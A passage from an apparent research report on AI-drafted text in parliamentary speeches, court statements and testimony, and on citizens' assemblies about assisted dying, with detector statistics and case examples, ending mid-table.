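The scoring could also contribute. Claude's ratings agreed well with a standard measure of members' ideology, but this doesn't show that Claude rates AI-written and human-written texts the same way. It may treat a chatbot's habitual talk of community and resilience as a sign of progressive views. Researchers could test this by asking a chatbot to rewrite old speeches without changing their positions and checking whether Claude's ratings change.

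### Written statements and motions in Britain and Sweden

The most careful study of parliamentary texts, *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026), examined only written documents. These were written statements to the UK Parliament, which ministers use to announce decisions, and motions in the Swedish parliament, which members use to propose them.

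Suvanto and colleagues began with 1,400 texts in each language from 2014 to 2020. A language model summarised each text, and a model then wrote a new version from the summary alone. The researchers trained a detector for each language on these pairs of original and AI-written texts. It gives every word and pair of adjacent words a positive or negative weight and adds up the weights. For example, "United Kingdom" counts towards AI and "UK" towards a human author, but no single phrase is decisive. When the researchers changed "United Kingdom" to "UK" in one AI-written passage, its score fell from 13.6 to 8.8, still far above zero, the dividing line between human and AI.

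They avoided transcribed speech because official transcripts keep traces of spontaneous talk even after editors remove filler words and correct the grammar. Language models do not easily imitate those traces on request. A detector trained on real and artificial transcripts might therefore learn to tell spontaneous speech from polished prose, and would be of little use on speeches that members read out.

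The table shows how many later texts the detectors flagged, first when run on each paragraph separately and then when run on the whole text.

| UK written statements | At least one paragraph | Whole text | Swedish motions | At least one paragraph | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.35% | 0.13% | | | |
| 2022 | 3.51% | 0.13% | 2021–22 | 0.99% | 0.03% |
| 2023 | 4.44% | 0.13% | 2022–23 | 1.66% | 0.11% |
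| 2024 | 6.09% | 0.29% | 2023–24 | 4.06% | 1.85% |
| 2025 | 8.09% | 0.23% | 2024–25 | 7.99% | 4.73% |
| 2026, to April | 15.45% | 2.12% | 2025–26, to April | 9.43% | 6.47% |

The share of UK statements with at least one flagged paragraph was more than six times as high in 2026 as in 2021, and among Swedish motions it rose more than ninefold. In recent years the detectors flagged far more whole texts in Sweden than in Britain, so British officials may be adding AI passages to statements they otherwise write themselves. But Suvanto and colleagues caution against comparing the countries directly, because the languages differ and so do the models that produced the training texts.

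The percentages suggest how quickly the offices that also prepare speeches have adopted AI, but they don't measure its use in debate, because none of these texts was delivered as a speech.

### Correcting a detector's count

The share of texts that a detector flags as AI-written can differ from the share that AI wrote, because detectors flag some human-written texts and miss some AI-written ones. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that a detector flags, and sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts that it flags. We can use both rates to estimate the share that AI wrote from the share that was flagged.

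The flagged texts consist of the AI-written texts that the detector catches and the human-written texts that it flags by mistake:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Rearranging this gives:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

For the UK statements, the 2021 figure can serve as the false positive rate, since ChatGPT did not exist and people had almost certainly written all of them. That makes it 0.0235. The flagged share in 2026 was 0.1545. If the detector's sensitivity is 0.9, then:

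(0.1545 − 0.0235) ÷ (0.9 − 0.0235) = 0.131 ÷ 0.8765 ≈ 0.15

About 15% of the statements contained AI writing, after correction for the detector's errors. This is close to the share flagged because the false alarms and the missed texts nearly cancel out. Out of 1,000 statements, the detector would catch 135 of the 150 with AI writing and wrongly flag 20 of the other 850, for a total of 155 flagged.

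If sensitivity is 0.6, the denominator falls to 0.5765 and the estimate rises to about 23%. The same calculation for the Swedish motions gives 9% or 14%. The lower sensitivity is plausible because Suvanto and colleagues tested their detectors on unedited chatbot text, and aides may rewrite a chatbot's draft before submitting it.

The false positive rate is also uncertain. The detector flagged 3.51% of the 2022 statements, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT. Taking 3.51% as the false positive rate lowers the two UK estimates to about 14% and 21%.

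False positives matter more when the flagged share is small. Decker's flagged share is 3% of floor speeches. If the detector's sensitivity is 0.9, the true share would be 3.3% with no false positives, but 1.1% with a false positive rate of 2%. In the second case, most of the flagged speeches would be false alarms.

Some evidence suggests that Pangram makes few such errors on parliamentary speech. Allen (2026), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies*, tested it on 600 English extracts from debates in the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. Pangram flagged none of the 300 from before ChatGPT, which suggests a false positive rate below about 1%. It flagged 43 of the 300 later extracts as wholly or partly AI-generated. The share flagged rose from 1% in 2024–25 to 15% in early 2026 and 27% after the 2026 election. Allen did not choose the extracts to represent all debate, so these aren't estimates for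 the whole Senedd, but the rise is too large to be due to chance.

Pangram's results for other parliaments look similar. Ritchie and Baxter (2026), in *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons*, report *The Economist*'s finding that the program flagged up to 20% of what Canadian members said in the chamber. Smith adds that the same analysis put the share at about the same level in Australia and about half that in the UK House of Commons.

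The formula corrects the total but can't identify which texts AI wrote. If sensitivity is 0.6, deleting every flagged UK statement from 2026 would still leave AI writing in about 11% of the rest.

### A speech with the drafting notes left in

On 9 June 2026 Bill Oliver, a Progressive Conservative member of the legislature in New Brunswick, Canada, gave a 34-minute speech on a bill. Partway through, he read out, "Here is a more developed and flowing version of the section." Later he began a sentence about what "this section adds", then stopped and excused himself. Gillham's *Politician Reading AI Residue Reveals a Larger AI Pattern* (2026) gives the times of both remarks in the official video. The remarks sound like a chatbot's comments to whoever was revising the text, and CBC's *MLA under scrutiny after reading AI-written speech in New Brunswick Legislature* (2026) reports that Oliver confirmed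 using AI to prepare the speech.

Unusually, the evidence of drafting in this case does not depend on a detector, so the case also provides a rough test of one. Gillham divided a transcript into 24 blocks, and the company's program classified 19 as likely AI. The other five may be passages that a person wrote, places where Oliver departed from the text, or AI text that the program missed.

Oliver does not seem to have used AI more than colleagues. In the year to May 2026, the program flagged 26.5% of Oliver's turns of more than 100 words, almost exactly the average for members who spoke often. It flagged more than half of the turns over 1,000 words. Long turns are more likely to be prepared, but detectors also work better on long texts, so actual AI use may differ less between long and short turns than these rates suggest. As in Congress, ceremonial speech stood out. The program flagged 59.3%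 of condolences and congratulations, compared with 21.5% of ministers' statements.

A few New Brunswick members mentioned AI, though none said that it had written a speech. One quoted an AI's definition of revenge, a moral concept that a researcher might want to hear the member explain. A researcher can at least find and remove such a quotation.

### "I rise to speak"

At Westminster, the argument has centred on the phrase "I rise to speak". In a debate on the Chagos Islands in September 2025, the Conservative member Tom Tugendhat accused Labour members of reading out text from ChatGPT. The Independent's *Labour MPs accused of using ChatGPT to write speeches* quotes him repeating the phrase three times and calling it an Americanism. PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI To Do Their Jobs* had searched the official record and found that members of both Houses had used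 the phrase 601 times in 2025 up to that point, compared with 131 in the first eight months of 2024 and 227 in the same months of 2023.

Labour's Mike Reader told PoliticsHome that many members used tools like ChatGPT every day to draft letters and speeches, and that an opening such as "I rise to speak in support of" was probably a sign of it. Reader may be right about some of those speeches, but counts of the phrase are weak evidence of AI use. They fell between 2023 and 2024 while ChatGPT was spreading, so something else must affect them. One likely cause is the 2024 general election, which closed Parliament for several weeks. The election also brought in many new members, who may have picked up the phrase from one another. Any later count would also include the three uses in Tugendhat's own speech.

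The words that chatbots overuse also change over time. In *How does congressmember use AI*, these words became less common in 2025 but stayed above their earlier level. Congressional offices may have used AI less that year, but the more likely explanation, according to the study, is that newer models had stopped overusing those words. As with "delve" in podcasts, a phrase can disappear from speeches even if AI still writes them.

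### Proposals for disclosure

Members hardly ever say when AI has drafted their words. Suvanto and colleagues searched the texts they studied for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "language model" and found no disclosure in either country. Gillham found two US senators who mentioned using AI, but neither said it had drafted a speech.

A bill before the New York State Senate, the *compulsory artificial narrative disclosure for official rhetoric (CANDOR) act* (2026), would require state legislators to announce AI-drafted remarks before delivering them. They would have to estimate what percentage AI had written and declare that the words were not the product of their "own organic intellect". The official record would carry a permanent warning beside the remarks of any legislator who did not comply. Legislators could not give a meaningful percentage if an aide had revised a chatbot's draft and they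 had then edited it themselves, and the humiliating wording would give them a reason not to disclose their use of AI.

Allen proposes a milder measure for the Senedd, in which each member would publish a statement of how their office uses AI, for instance for research but not for speeches, and update it every few months. Researchers could then compare offices that draft with AI to offices that don't. The statements would be reliable only if members were honest and knew how their staff used AI.

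The European Union's new transparency rules for AI-generated content took effect on 2 August 2026. Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* quotes Suvanto as saying that the rules are rather vague and exempt text that AI has only helped edit. It is too early to know whether the rules will lead members to disclose more of their AI use.

### Whom legislators speak for

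Legislators are not a fair sample of the public's moral views, although voters choose them as representatives. They are richer and better educated than most of their constituents. In the House of Commons elected in 2024, about 40% of members were women, and nearly a quarter had gone to private schools, compared with about 7% of the population. Members often make moral arguments about people who live on benefits or work night shifts, but few have recently done either themselves.

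Party discipline affects what members of parliament say. On most votes, party managers known as whips tell members how to vote, and those who defy them can lose their chance of promotion. A member with doubts about a benefits bill may defend it anyway or stay out of the debate. *Speech as data for the politics and partisanship of legislators*, an Oxford thesis, uses millions of parliamentary statements to measure party loyalty as well as political positions. That loyalty is a problem for research on moral views, because a speech may contain the party's reasons rather than the member's.

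Some parties also get more time to speak. Conservatives gave about 59% of the speeches from 2015 to 2022 that Koniaris and colleagues collected. The party governed throughout that period, and ministers have to answer many questions, but it never won more than 44% of the national vote. A researcher who counted moral arguments without adjusting for party would overrepresent the government's views.

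Members also have their constituencies in mind. A tribute to a local firefighter can win goodwill at home and carries no political risk in Parliament. Members increasingly address people watching clips online as well. Savage (2026), in *Social media has made parliamentary debates dumber and more boring*, cites *Economist* figures that put the average speech in the UK Parliament at almost 1,000 words in 1938 and 460 recently, with a steep decline after Twitter introduced video. Social media may not be the only cause. Short speeches for an online audience leave little room to answer an opponent's argument.

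### The assisted dying debates

The UK Parliament traditionally holds free votes, in which party whips do not tell members how to vote, on questions of conscience such as abortion and the death penalty. These votes provide some of the best data on moral views in any parliamentary record.

A recent example is the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill, which proposed to let adults in England and Wales who were expected to die within six months ask for help to end their lives. The House of Commons approved it in principle on 29 November 2024, by 330 votes to 275, and passed an amended version on 20 June 2025, by 314 to 291. Members of both main parties and of the Cabinet voted on both sides.

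Supporters argued that dying people should be able to refuse further suffering and choose the time of their death. Opponents feared that elderly or disabled patients would feel pressure to die, or would choose death because they couldn't get good palliative care. Many members described the death of a parent or a patient. Several of these arguments conflict, so members had to say how much weight they gave to each, and why. Because the official record lists every vote by name, a researcher can also compare a member's reasons with their vote, which had consequences.

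A free vote removes the whips' instructions but doesn't make the members more like the public. Opinion polls at the time generally found a clear majority in favour of assisted dying in principle, often two-thirds or more, but only 52% of the votes cast in June 2025 were for the bill. Some of the difference may reflect doubts about this bill rather than the principle. Either way, the debates are better for finding out which arguments people make than for estimating how many people accept them.

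None of the detector studies looked at these debates separately, but the debates' timing makes heavy AI use less likely. Allen found AI writing in only 1% of the Senedd extracts from 2024–25, and the sharpest rise in UK written statements came in 2026. However, Reader's comments show that some members were already using chatbots for speeches. A free vote may have made members more likely to write their own speeches, or it may have made those without a party briefing more likely to ask a chatbot for the arguments on each side.

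Interventions and the replies to them are the parts of the debates least exposed to AI writing. When an opponent of assisted dying asks whether a patient could choose death to spare the family expense, the supporter has to answer within seconds. Either member may still have rehearsed with a chatbot or absorbed its arguments, for example by asking it the same question the night before. Passages in which a member departs from a prepared text to answer an earlier speaker are the next least exposed. Personal stories are harder to judge, because the member supplies the events but a chatbot may have arranged them and drawn the moral. Opening speeches, and any others that members read from start to finish, are the most exposed.

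Most interventions are too short for a detector to judge reliably, and few contain a complete argument. They are easier to understand when read with the passage they interrupt and the reply, even if that passage was prepared. The official video can show whether a member was looking at a page.

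## Courtroom speech

People in a criminal court talk about a particular wrong, who was to blame and what should happen to that person. Their words can have serious consequences, since a judge who believes an apology may shorten a sentence. Most hearings are open to the public and many courts record them, although transcripts can be expensive and contain mistakes. But much courtroom speech starts as a written document, and a chatbot may have written some of it.

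The table lists the main kinds of courtroom speech, roughly from most to least exposed to AI drafting. Cross-examination is questioning by the opposing side.

| Kind of speech | Who composes it | What they can prepare | Moral content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologies, character references and victims' statements | The defendant, a friend or employer, or the victim, often with help | Everything | Remorse, pleas for mercy, blame, forgiveness |
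| Lawyers' argument | A lawyer, or a litigant without one | Speeches, but only some replies to the judge | Reasons for blame or leniency, on a client's behalf |
| Witness statements | Often a lawyer, after interviewing the witness | Everything | Mostly facts, with some accusations and excuses |
| Answers under cross-examination | The witness, while speaking | Answers to likely questions | Justifications, admissions, denials |
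| Sentencing remarks | The judge | Nearly everything | Blame, mitigation and reasons for the punishment |

### An apology and a message of forgiveness

Defendants have long written letters of apology with help from lawyers and relatives. In February 2026, a woman who had burned down her rented house and later bitten a police officer came before Judge Tom Gilbert for sentencing in Christchurch, New Zealand. According to Futurism, she had submitted one letter to the judge and another to the victims. Gilbert had asked two AI tools to draft a letter expressing remorse to a judge. ABA Journal's *Judge skeptical over remorse of defendant who used AI* quotes him as concluding that the defendant's letters were AI-generated, "albeit with tweaks around the edges".

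The comparison alone was a weak test, because apologies to judges tend to follow a pattern, and someone copying it without AI might write much the same letter. But the defendant then admitted using AI to "help", according to the Otago Daily Times' *Christchurch arsonist caught using AI to write apology letters*. Her lawyer argued that some people cannot find the right words and should not be blamed for using AI. Gilbert agreed that AI was a good tool for such people, but thought that using it to draft an apology undermined the sentiments. The prosecutor accepted that the defendant might still be remorseful.

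Gilbert started from a sentence of 45 months and took off 5% for remorse, 15% for guilty pleas and 20% for the defendant's background and mental health, which left 27 months. The defendant's lawyer had asked for 10% for remorse, which would have shortened the sentence by a little over two more months.

In Arizona in May 2025, an AI likeness of Christopher Pelkey addressed the man who had shot him dead in a road-rage incident. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the script. Her husband and a business partner made the video from a photograph and a recording of Pelkey, using several AI tools. Kim (2025), in *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him*, reports that the likeness first said it was an AI recreation, then told the killer, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives."

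Wales had not forgiven the killer. She told Kim that she had struggled with her own statement but could hear her brother's voice forgiving the killer, and that writing from her brother's point of view came naturally.

In Christchurch, the defendant signed letters that AI had drafted, whereas in Arizona, AI voiced words that a person had written. The Christchurch letters show that she was willing to put her name to a conventional apology. They are poor evidence of how she judged what she had done, because her own tweaks may be the most informative part and nobody knows which those were.

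The Arizona video is good evidence of what Wales believed her brother valued. It cannot show that Pelkey forgave his killer, because Pelkey died before he could consider the question. It also gives a misleading impression of Wales's own opinion, because the family had asked for the maximum sentence. The judge, Todd Lang, said he loved the video and that he had not heard Pelkey ask for the maximum.

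A text-only detector would probably classify the letters as AI-written and the video's script as human-written, and both results would be correct. But a dataset that listed Pelkey as the speaker would attribute to him forgiveness that neither he nor his sister had given. A researcher could keep the statement by listing Wales as its author and describing it as her account of her brother's values.

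This is possible only because the family explained how they made the video. By contrast, in *Mendones v Cushman & Wakefield*, a US civil case described by the law firm Ashurst, a litigant submitted deepfake videos as evidence. The court noticed the witness's "robotic" behaviour and dismissed the case.

Nobody seems to have published a count of AI use in apologies, character references or victims' statements. The Christchurch prosecutor said she had never seen an AI-generated apology before, but she may have read some without recognising them.

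### Argument by lawyers and by people without them

A defence lawyer who asks for mercy is doing a job and may privately think the client deserves none. What lawyers say in court is therefore better evidence of which moral reasons they expect to persuade the court than of what they believe.

Courts often allow AI in written argument. The Land and Environment Court of New South Wales, Australia, permits it if the author verifies, without relying on AI alone, that every legal reference exists, is accurate and is relevant (NSW Department of Communities and Justice, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)*, 2025).

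At a hearing in Illinois, the lawyer Tom Applewhite typed into a chatbot each time Judge Nancy Rosenstengel asked a question, then read largely from his phone. *Lawyer Caught Reading AI Answers Off His Phone* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that when Rosenstengel asked, Applewhite admitted he was using AI, and that he continued after she told him to argue the case himself. In an order of 30 November 2026, Rosenstengel prohibited lawyers and people representing themselves from using AI while presenting an argument or during trial. *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom* (Davis, 2026) reports that the ban applies in her own court. Questions from a judge normally force lawyers to depart from what they have prepared, so without Rosenstengel's account, a researcher reading a transcript might have taken Applewhite's answers for unscripted speech.

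People without lawyers have more reason to use AI, because they may have nobody else to draft for them. The available measurements are of complaints, the documents that open civil cases in US federal courts. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined 12,842 complaints filed pro se (without a lawyer) between the 2018 and 2025 fiscal years, in civil rights cases and a broad category of other claims under federal statutes.

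Cohen-Sasson ranked the complaints on three features associated with AI writing: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots use often and a varied vocabulary. The study flagged complaints with a high combined score, then subtracted the share of pre-ChatGPT complaints that scored as high from the share of later ones. This left 13.9% for complaints written in free form and 4.3% for those on standard court forms. The first figure rose to 15.4% with a looser cut-off and fell to 10.3% with a stricter one.

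The subtraction allows for people who have always written in this style, but it cannot identify who used AI. The share of complaints in which all three features were strongly present also rose, from 2.1% before ChatGPT to 8.3% afterwards, which suggests a common cause.

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, ran Pangram, the detector that Decker applied to the *Congressional Record*, on a sample of 200 federal civil complaints from each year, including complaints by lawyers. Pangram flagged 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. With a sample of 200, the true flagged share for 2026 could plausibly be between about 13% and 24%.

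Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the published test of Pangram's accuracy did not include legal writing. Shah and Levy's data partly address this objection. Pangram flagged only one of their 800 legal complaints from 2019 to 2022 as AI-written, so false positives seem to be rare. The data do not show how much AI writing Pangram misses.

Many people who file written complaints never testify. Among the free-form cases in Cohen-Sasson's data that had ended, 47.8% of those with flagged complaints ended before the defendant answered, compared with 39% of the others. People who draft with AI may therefore be less likely to reach a hearing where they speak. Those who do may draw on an account of their grievance that a chatbot wrote.

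### Rules for witness statements

In civil trials in England, witnesses usually give their main evidence in a written statement. They confirm in court that it is true, and then the other side questions them. A recording of the hearing may therefore not include much of the testimony. Lawyers commonly draft these statements after interviewing the witness, so the wording was often not the witness's own even before ChatGPT.

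The Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also known as Practice Note SC Gen 23, bans AI-generated content in witness statements, character references and affidavits, which are sworn written statements. It also prohibits using AI to embellish, strengthen, dilute or rephrase a witness's evidence. The version for the state's Land and Environment Court requires each document to include a declaration that AI did not generate its content.

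The Local Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note* (2026) adopted the Supreme Court's rules for all Local Court proceedings from 12 January 2026. This court hears most of the state's criminal cases. The rules also cover other material tendered in evidence, so they would probably apply to an apology like the ones in Christchurch if a lawyer submitted it to the Local Court.

However, they let a witness use AI for work that is "merely preparatory" to drafting, which could include organising memories before writing them down. The Land and Environment Court also exempts software that only corrects spelling or grammar. But Abdulhai and colleagues found that chatbots asked only to correct grammar can also change the meaning, so a witness could break the ban on rephrasing without noticing.

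In mid-2026, England and Wales were still considering how to handle AI in court documents. In February the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, had proposed that lawyers declare they had not used AI to prepare witness statements for trial. Other documents would need no declaration if a named lawyer took responsibility for them, according to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*.

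People who responded to the consultation disagreed about the proposal for witness statements. Some worried that AI might change evidence in ways that were not immediately obvious. The Civil Justice Council's working group questioned whether a new rule was needed, since witnesses already sign statements of truth and face cross-examination. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI* (2026) reports that the group would keep studying the question and expected to publish a final report later in the year. The group's terms of reference, set out in the council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), were to consider rules for legal representatives, so its proposed declaration might not cover people who write their own statements.

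A witness's declaration that they wrote without AI cannot prove it, but it is better evidence than researchers have for most parliamentary speeches, because a false declaration in a sworn document can have serious consequences.

### Why cross-examination resists drafting but not rehearsal

Under cross-examination, a witness doesn't know exactly what the next question will be and has to answer within seconds, usually without notes. Suppose a woman accused of neglecting her elderly father has prepared to say, "I always put his needs first." The lawyer asks why she left him alone for a weekend after his fall. She replies that she hadn't slept properly for a month and thought her brother should take a turn. She composed this answer herself, and it contains an excuse and a view of what siblings owe each other.

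Many witnesses' answers are less useful because lawyers often ask leading questions that invite a "yes" or "no", to control what the witness tells the court. The moral claim may then be mostly in the question, which the lawyer could have drafted with AI.

Witnesses can still predict many of the topics and practise their answers. The Court of Appeal's *R v FGD* (2026) concerned a rape trial in England in which the complainant had used AI to prepare for court. During the trial, a download of the complainant's phone revealed a summary of their account and 24 likely questions with suggested answers, under headings such as "On Consent and Capacity". The AI had offered to show the complainant how "strong and consistent" the account was. (The defence did not accept that AI had written the documents, but the appeal proceeded on the basis that it had.)

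English law allows people to familiarise a witness with court procedure but not to coach the witness on the evidence, as the law firm Dechert explains in its account of the case. Coaching can affect even honest witnesses, who may change the emphasis of their account without realising it. US lawyers have more freedom to rehearse answers with their witnesses, so American testimony may also contain a good deal of human coaching.

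The trial judge halted the prosecution because he thought a fair trial had become impossible. On 4 June 2026 the Court of Appeal reversed his decision and ordered a retrial. The complainant had given their main evidence in a recorded police interview, apparently years before using AI, so only the answers in cross-examination were in doubt. The jury could also see exactly what the AI had suggested, whereas conversations with a human coach usually leave no full record. The court still warned that all witnesses should be firmly discouraged from preparing their evidence with AI.

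A researcher could similarly compare a witness's early interview with their later testimony. An argument or justification that appears only in the testimony might have come from rehearsal, although people also remember more, reconsider events and talk to friends. Few researchers will have a chatbot's suggestions to compare with the testimony.

### Devices that prompt witnesses

Even under cross-examination, a witness can be fed words to recite. The claimant in the English smart-glasses case paused before answering, and his interpreter heard interference coming from around him. After the judge made him remove the glasses, a voice came from his phone. He blamed ChatGPT, but Legal Futures' *High Court* reports that the judge did not believe him and found that somebody had been speaking to him during his evidence, so the prompting came from a person, not AI. The judge also found that others had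 prepared his written statements.

A US case provides better evidence of AI prompting. During a video deposition (sworn questioning before trial), lawyers for Delta Air Lines noticed that a woman suing the company was reading from her screen. She admitted that ChatGPT was open but refused to say whether she was entering the questions. Exterro's *Can ChatGPT Co-Counsel Your Deposition?* reports that the judge forbade her to use AI to help her answer and later dismissed the case because she repeatedly failed to provide evidence.

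Remote questioning makes such prompting harder to detect. In March 2026 a Florida court considered whether a plaintiff who had apparently used AI throughout her lawsuit could give a deposition by video. The court gave more weight to the other side's inability to monitor her AI use than to her reasons for appearing remotely (EDRM, 2026).

New York banned recording-capable smart glasses from all 1,240 of its state courts, starting on 20 July 2026 (Novak, 2026, *Smart Glasses Banned in New York Courtrooms Statewide*). *England and Wales ban Meta Glasses from courtrooms* (Bonk, 2026) reports a similar ban. New York's stated reason was to prevent secret recording. Its ban also removes one way to coach a witness, though it would not stop coaching through a hidden earpiece.

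These incidents came to light because the witness paused, read from a screen or had a noisy phone, so we can't infer from them how many others went unnoticed. Answers that a witness gives in the courtroom, without a device or notes, are less likely to contain AI writing than answers given by video.

### Sentencing remarks

When judges pass sentence, they explain how blameworthy the offender was, what counts in the offender's favour and why the punishment is appropriate. Their remarks often contain more explicit moral reasoning than witnesses are allowed to give. The Spinoff published Justice Mander's remarks in sentencing the terrorist who murdered 51 people at two Christchurch mosques as *No minimum term would be sufficient to denounce your crimes* (2020). Mander told him that detention until death "would not exhaust the requirements of punishment and denunciation".

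That sentence predates ChatGPT. Judges usually prepare remarks in serious cases and read them out, so AI could now help with the drafting. Their professional duty to reach their own decisions does not rule out AI in the text. In October 2025 two US federal judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI in preparing court orders that contained errors. Nobody seems to have measured AI use in sentencing remarks, so the remarks' position in the table is based on judges' training and duties, not detector results. The exchanges before a sentence may be less likely to contain AI writing. When the prosecutor, the defence lawyer and Gilbert discussed whether AI had spoiled an apology, each was responding to what the others had just said.

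Sentencing remarks also combine a judge's opinions with legal requirements. While sentencing a man to life imprisonment, a judge of the High Court of New Zealand (2026) explained that the account of the facts reflected the jury's guilty verdict and, beyond that, the judge's own view of the evidence. Statutes and earlier cases also limit the punishment, so a judge may have to justify a sentence they consider too harsh.

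### Whom the courts hear

Criminal defendants are people whom police have caught and prosecutors have charged. They are disproportionately young, male and poor, and in many countries some ethnic minorities are overrepresented. Māori, for example, make up less than a fifth of New Zealand's population but about half of its prisoners. Differences in offending and decisions about whom to stop, charge and imprison both contribute to such gaps. Victims who do not report a crime are missing from courtroom speech.

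Civil courts have a different imbalance, with men making up most of the litigants in one study. Cohen-Sasson used software to infer the sex of people who had filed free-form complaints since ChatGPT's release. Among those whose names it could classify with reasonable confidence, women made up 19.7% of the people with AI-flagged complaints and 15% of the rest. A less strict setting raised both figures by about seven percentage points, so the exact shares are uncertain.

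Guilty pleas settle most criminal cases before any witness testifies. In US federal courts, about nine in ten defendants plead guilty and only about one in fifty goes to trial. Courts encourage guilty pleas. In another arson case, the High Court of New Zealand (2026) reduced a man's sentence by 15% for a plea that had saved resources and spared the family a trial. A defendant who pleads guilty usually avoids cross-examination, which produces some of the speech that is hardest to draft. The court may hear from the defendant only through a lawyer's argument and a letter of apology, which are among the easiest to draft.

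Even at trial, defendants can often choose not to testify, and lawyers call witnesses they think will help their side. The rules of evidence limit what those witnesses can say. A neighbour may describe hearing a scream but usually can't tell the jury that the defendant is a wicked man who deserves prison. Wales told Kim that she had held back her emotions through two trials to avoid influencing the jury, and had looked forward to the sentencing because the family could finally react.

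Pelkey's sister gathered 48 statements about him from people such as his former teacher and fellow soldiers. The ten people who spoke at the hearing were there to support Pelkey, so their statements cannot show how the wider community judged the killing. His family could ask for the maximum sentence in Arizona, whereas victims in England and Wales may describe the harm they suffered but are not supposed to give an opinion on the punishment. A researcher who compared the two places might mistake this legal difference for a difference in how vengeful people are.

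Defendants have a strong incentive to express remorse because it can shorten their sentences. Those who claim innocence can't easily apologise for the crime without undermining their defence. In the second New Zealand arson case, the judge refused a discount for remorse partly because the man had considered arguing that he did not light the fire. Courtroom apologies therefore come mainly from people who have admitted guilt and can gain from sounding sorry, whether or not they use AI.

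Jurors usually represent the public better than anyone else in the courtroom. Courts summon them at random from sources such as the electoral roll, but excuse some people, and lawyers may challenge others. Jurors must decide together whether a witness is honest, a person acted reasonably or someone is guilty. They talk without a script to people who may disagree, and their decision affects the people in the case.

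Researchers can rarely hear juries deliberate. In England and Wales, it is generally a crime for jurors to reveal what they said in the jury room or for anyone else to ask them. US jurors can often speak after a trial, but their recollections are a poor substitute for a recording. Researchers in Arizona were allowed to film the deliberations of 50 civil juries around 2000. More recent evidence has to come mainly from mock juries, in which volunteers discuss a staged or summarised trial and know that their verdict will not send anyone to prison.

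## Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose ordinary people by lottery to study a public question and recommend what to do about it. Their discussions are similar to a jury's, but they take place in front of facilitators and observers rather than in secret, and organisers often record them. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of such assemblies worldwide at more than 1,000. Members have no party whips or clients to satisfy. In an assembly on a moral question, they also discuss that question for days, whereas fewer than one in twenty snippets of everyday talk had any moral content.

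### From invitation to vote

The organisers first contact thousands of people at random, by letter or phone, and ask whether they would be willing to take part. A computer program then draws a group of volunteers that resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. Choosing people by lottery like this is called sortition.

Members read briefing papers and question experts, campaigners and people with personal experience of the issue. They talk in small groups, usually with a facilitator who keeps order and encourages quieter members to speak. The groups write down proposals, members or staff combine these into a draft, and the whole assembly amends and votes on it. A citizens' jury follows much the same steps with fewer people.

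The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll, which produces survey results instead of recommendations. A random sample of people answer a questionnaire, read a briefing, discuss the issue in small groups, question experts and then answer the same questionnaire again. They don't have to agree on anything or write anything together. Some polls also have a control group, who answer both questionnaires without the discussion, to show how far opinions would have moved anyway. If someone records the group discussions, researchers also get some of the participants' reasons for their opinions.

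### Two assemblies on assisted dying

The French Citizens' Convention on the End of Life first met on 9 December 2022, nine days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The prime minister had asked whether the rules and services for dying people suited their situations or needed to change, according to *Rapport de la Convention citoyenne sur la fin de vie, Avril 2023* (2023), a summary from the Paris public hospitals (AP-HP). CESE, a council that advises the French government and parliament, organised the convention, which brought together 184 members for nine sessions totalling 27 days.

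In February 2023, 84% of those voting said that the existing system did not address every situation. They voted 75% to 19% to allow "active assistance in dying", which covers assisted suicide and euthanasia (Le Quotidien du Médecin, *La convention citoyenne favorable à une aide active à mourir*). Of the 184 members, 167 were present (Vie publique, *Convention citoyenne sur la fin de vie*, 2023). In April the members adopted their final report with 92% in favour, 3% against and 5% abstaining, according to CESE.

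If attendance was similar at both votes, most of the members who opposed assisted dying must have voted for a report that recommended it. One member, Jean-Noël Jourdan, later told a committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that 184 citizens could not possibly agree on a single position. Members may have voted for the report because they thought it described their debate fairly. The separate vote on assisted dying is therefore a much better measure of support for it than the 92% vote for the report.

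The second assembly was a smaller citizens' jury on assisted dying in England. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British organisation that studies ethical questions in medicine, ran it over eight weeks from April to June 2024. The council's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* (2026), a briefing for members of parliament, explains that it chose 30 people to match the population in both demographics and existing views on assisted dying.

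The jurors considered whether to change the law on assisted dying, the strongest reasons for and against a change, what a new law should include and exclude, and what should happen if the law stayed the same (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, *England's first Citizens' Jury to explore public views on assisted dying*, 2024). Of the 28 jurors who voted, 20 favoured a change in the law, 7 opposed it and one was undecided.

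Both organisers published more than the votes. The French report has annexes with detailed voting results and testimonies from members. In England, the council released a film of the jury, reflections by three jurors and an independent evaluation. It also commissioned two nationally representative surveys of 2,000 people, so readers can compare the jurors' conclusions with the opinions of people who had not taken part (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, 2025).

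### A lottery among volunteers

Organisers can't make people attend, so they can only hold the lottery among those who say yes. In an invented example, organisers invite 10,000 people to fill 100 seats, and 400 volunteer. Graduates make up 35% of the population but 60% of the volunteers. A simple draw would seat about 60 graduates, so the organisers set quotas to match the population, with 35 seats for graduates and 65 for everyone else.

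| | Invited | Volunteers | Seats | A volunteer's chance of a seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 3,500 | 240 | 35 | 15% |
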